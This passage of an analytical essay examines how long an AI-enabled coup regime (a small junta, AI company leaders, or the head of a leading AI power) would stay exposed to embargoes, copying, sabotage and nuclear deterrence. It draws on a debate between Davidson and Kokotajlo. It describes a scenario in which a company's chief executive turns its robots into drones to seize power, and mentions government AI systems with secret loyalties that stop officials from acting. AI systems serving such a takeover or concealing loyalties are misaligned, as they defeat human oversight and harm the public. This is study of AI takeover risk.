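Davidson is most worried by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow quickly in the twentieth century. In 2024 OpenAI published a graph of how its o1 model improved when it had more computing power to answer questions, and Davidson says the graph alone made it much easier to build similar models. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who have the factories and skilled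 workers. German companies would then build many of the new robots in Germany.

To prevent this, the American government would have to block a huge number of profitable sales. Companies would resist, and many voters would dislike making everyone poorer, including themselves, so that their country could dominate other democracies. Davidson says a small group that had staged a coup might be willing to block the sales anyway. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could also enforce the ban.

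An embargo meant to punish such a coup would deprive the regime of machines and materials, but it would also help the regime keep its technology from spreading, as it wants to. Other governments would do better to stop selling it lithography machines while continuing to buy its products and take them apart, though the regime would have little reason to sell to them.

### How long a lead would have to last

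Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote much of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, thinks a much shorter lead would be enough. He argues in the comments on the Forethought essay that spying and copying happen at human speed. If AI made one country's research 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart, and anything they copied would be obsolete by then. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a lead of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo, though he is not sure an embargo would work.

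Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI too, either from the leader's own companies or from a rival about six months behind. But he conceded that during very rapid progress, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast, so copying could be too slow. He expects rapid software progress to level off eventually, which might give other countries years to catch up while industry was still changing. Kokotajlo doubts they would have that long, because he expects factories and robots to improve almost as quickly as software.

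They also disagree about how much power a single supplier would have. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse to work with the leader, wait six months and deal with the leader's rival instead. Kokotajlo answered that a leader with superhuman AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff, or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines in less than six months. Davidson doubted that hacking would be enough, because such companies keep secrets on computers with no internet connection and in their employees' heads. He also thought it would take many months to rebuild what ASML had made from years of its suppliers' output.

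China has spent years trying to build its own chipmaking machines and still hasn't finished, which supports Davidson. But Chinese engineers have not had superhuman AI to help them, and neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo can point to a real case where engineers did. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might sabotage rival AI projects for years. If so, ASML would gain nothing by waiting, because no other customer with comparable AI would appear.

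### Nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, objected that a country cannot dominate a nuclear-armed state just by having a larger economy. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on AI risks, he said that contests between nuclear states depend more on which side will take greater risks than on which is richer.

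Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with this. He replied that a country that settled space could control nearly all of humanity's resources even if it never controlled Russia or North Korea. He also thought such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them. Pimpale (2026) similarly argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy's co-author, Nikita Lalwani, accepts that very fast progress could change the calculation.

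For now, Winter-Levy has the better argument, because finding every missile submarine and mobile launcher is extremely difficult and a leader would have to be almost certain of success. But deterrence would protect both a coup regime in a nuclear state and its nuclear rivals. It would give less protection to the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of what the regime would need and have no nuclear weapons. All three rely on the United States for protection, so a coup there would leave them in a very weak position.

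### Three possible rulers

The table compares a junta in a small state, the leaders of an AI company and the head of a leading AI power. The times are rough judgements of how long each would remain exposed to foreign pressure.

| Who seizes power | What they start with | How long they would remain exposed | Whether fear would make others act sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junta in a small state | Rented or downloaded AI, few chips | Indefinitely, unless a patron steps in | Probably not |
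| Leaders of an AI company | The best models, but little industry | About nine months to nine years | Yes, starting with their own government |
| Head of a leading AI power | Models, chips, an army and usually nuclear weapons | A decade or more at today's pace, perhaps months to a few years if AI transforms industry | Yes, especially rival powers |

Small juntas would be the easiest to hurt by cutting off foreign AI. When Washington cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, African governments learned of it from the news three days later, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Hosting a model locally would not necessarily help, because American export controls usually apply to the technology and the company wherever the server is. The Atlantic Council estimates that African states could take five to ten years to jointly build their own AI capacity, and a suspended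 junta could hardly count on sharing it.

A junta could still run an open-weight model on chips it already had. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* puts the share of the world's AI supercomputing power outside the United States and China at 10 per cent, so most small states have few chips for a junta to seize. Other governments would therefore have little reason to fear that the junta might become self-sufficient, and would probably bargain with it as slowly as they have with earlier juntas.

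An AI company's leaders would have to get much further before they could stop depending on others. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make small drones and uses the drones to seize power.

A calculation in Davidson's Forethought essay shows how hard the industrial part would be. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would need about nine doublings to overtake everyone else, even if they built nothing more. That would take nine months if its capital doubled every month, and almost nine years if it doubled every year, which was Davidson's original estimate for the period just after AI could do all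 human work. He later suggested that a lead of six months and $250 billion of capital was more plausible, which would require nearly 11 doublings in six months, or one about every 17 days. He said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

The company would be exposed for most of this time, because it could not hide an industry of that size. Its own government could cut off its electricity, seize its data centres or arrest its executives more easily than any foreign government could. Foreign suppliers could also refuse to sell it machines. But if the executives already controlled the government through AI systems with secret loyalties, officials might not act in time. Once the executives had openly taken over the state, they would have its army, its diplomats and any nuclear weapons, and other countries would have to deal with them as with any other leaders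 of a leading AI power.

The head of such a power would start in the strongest position. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes the United States and China as owning their AI systems from the hardware up and being largely able to compel their companies to cooperate. This somewhat overstates their independence, since both still need foreign chipmaking equipment. An embargo on that equipment would work only if the regime failed to build replacements before its existing chips wore out. More capable AI at the start would make that failure less likely.

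Foreign governments would therefore have good reason to act early. The Council on Foreign Relations says that reversing even an ordinary coup often requires quick and decisive action. Yet a self-coup by an elected leader can take months to recognise, and allies might still be arguing about whether it had happened while the regime stockpiled chips. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that a ruler who seized one government would still have much to do before controlling other countries. That might persuade cautious allies that it was safe to wait.

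Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the effort to prevent it from succeeding. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Kokotajlo expects that a leader who foresaw a rival catching up within six months would also look for ways to slow the rival down first.

Sabotage of this kind would probably do little to deter a coup, because it would be aimed at dominance in AI, not at how a ruler took power. China would have much the same reason to sabotage American data centres under an elected president, so American plotters would face most of that risk whether or not they acted. A coup might increase the risk if China thought the new ruler more reckless or more willing to cut off trade. America's allies would be the governments most likely to object to the coup itself,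 but they would also have the most to fear from attacking the United States.
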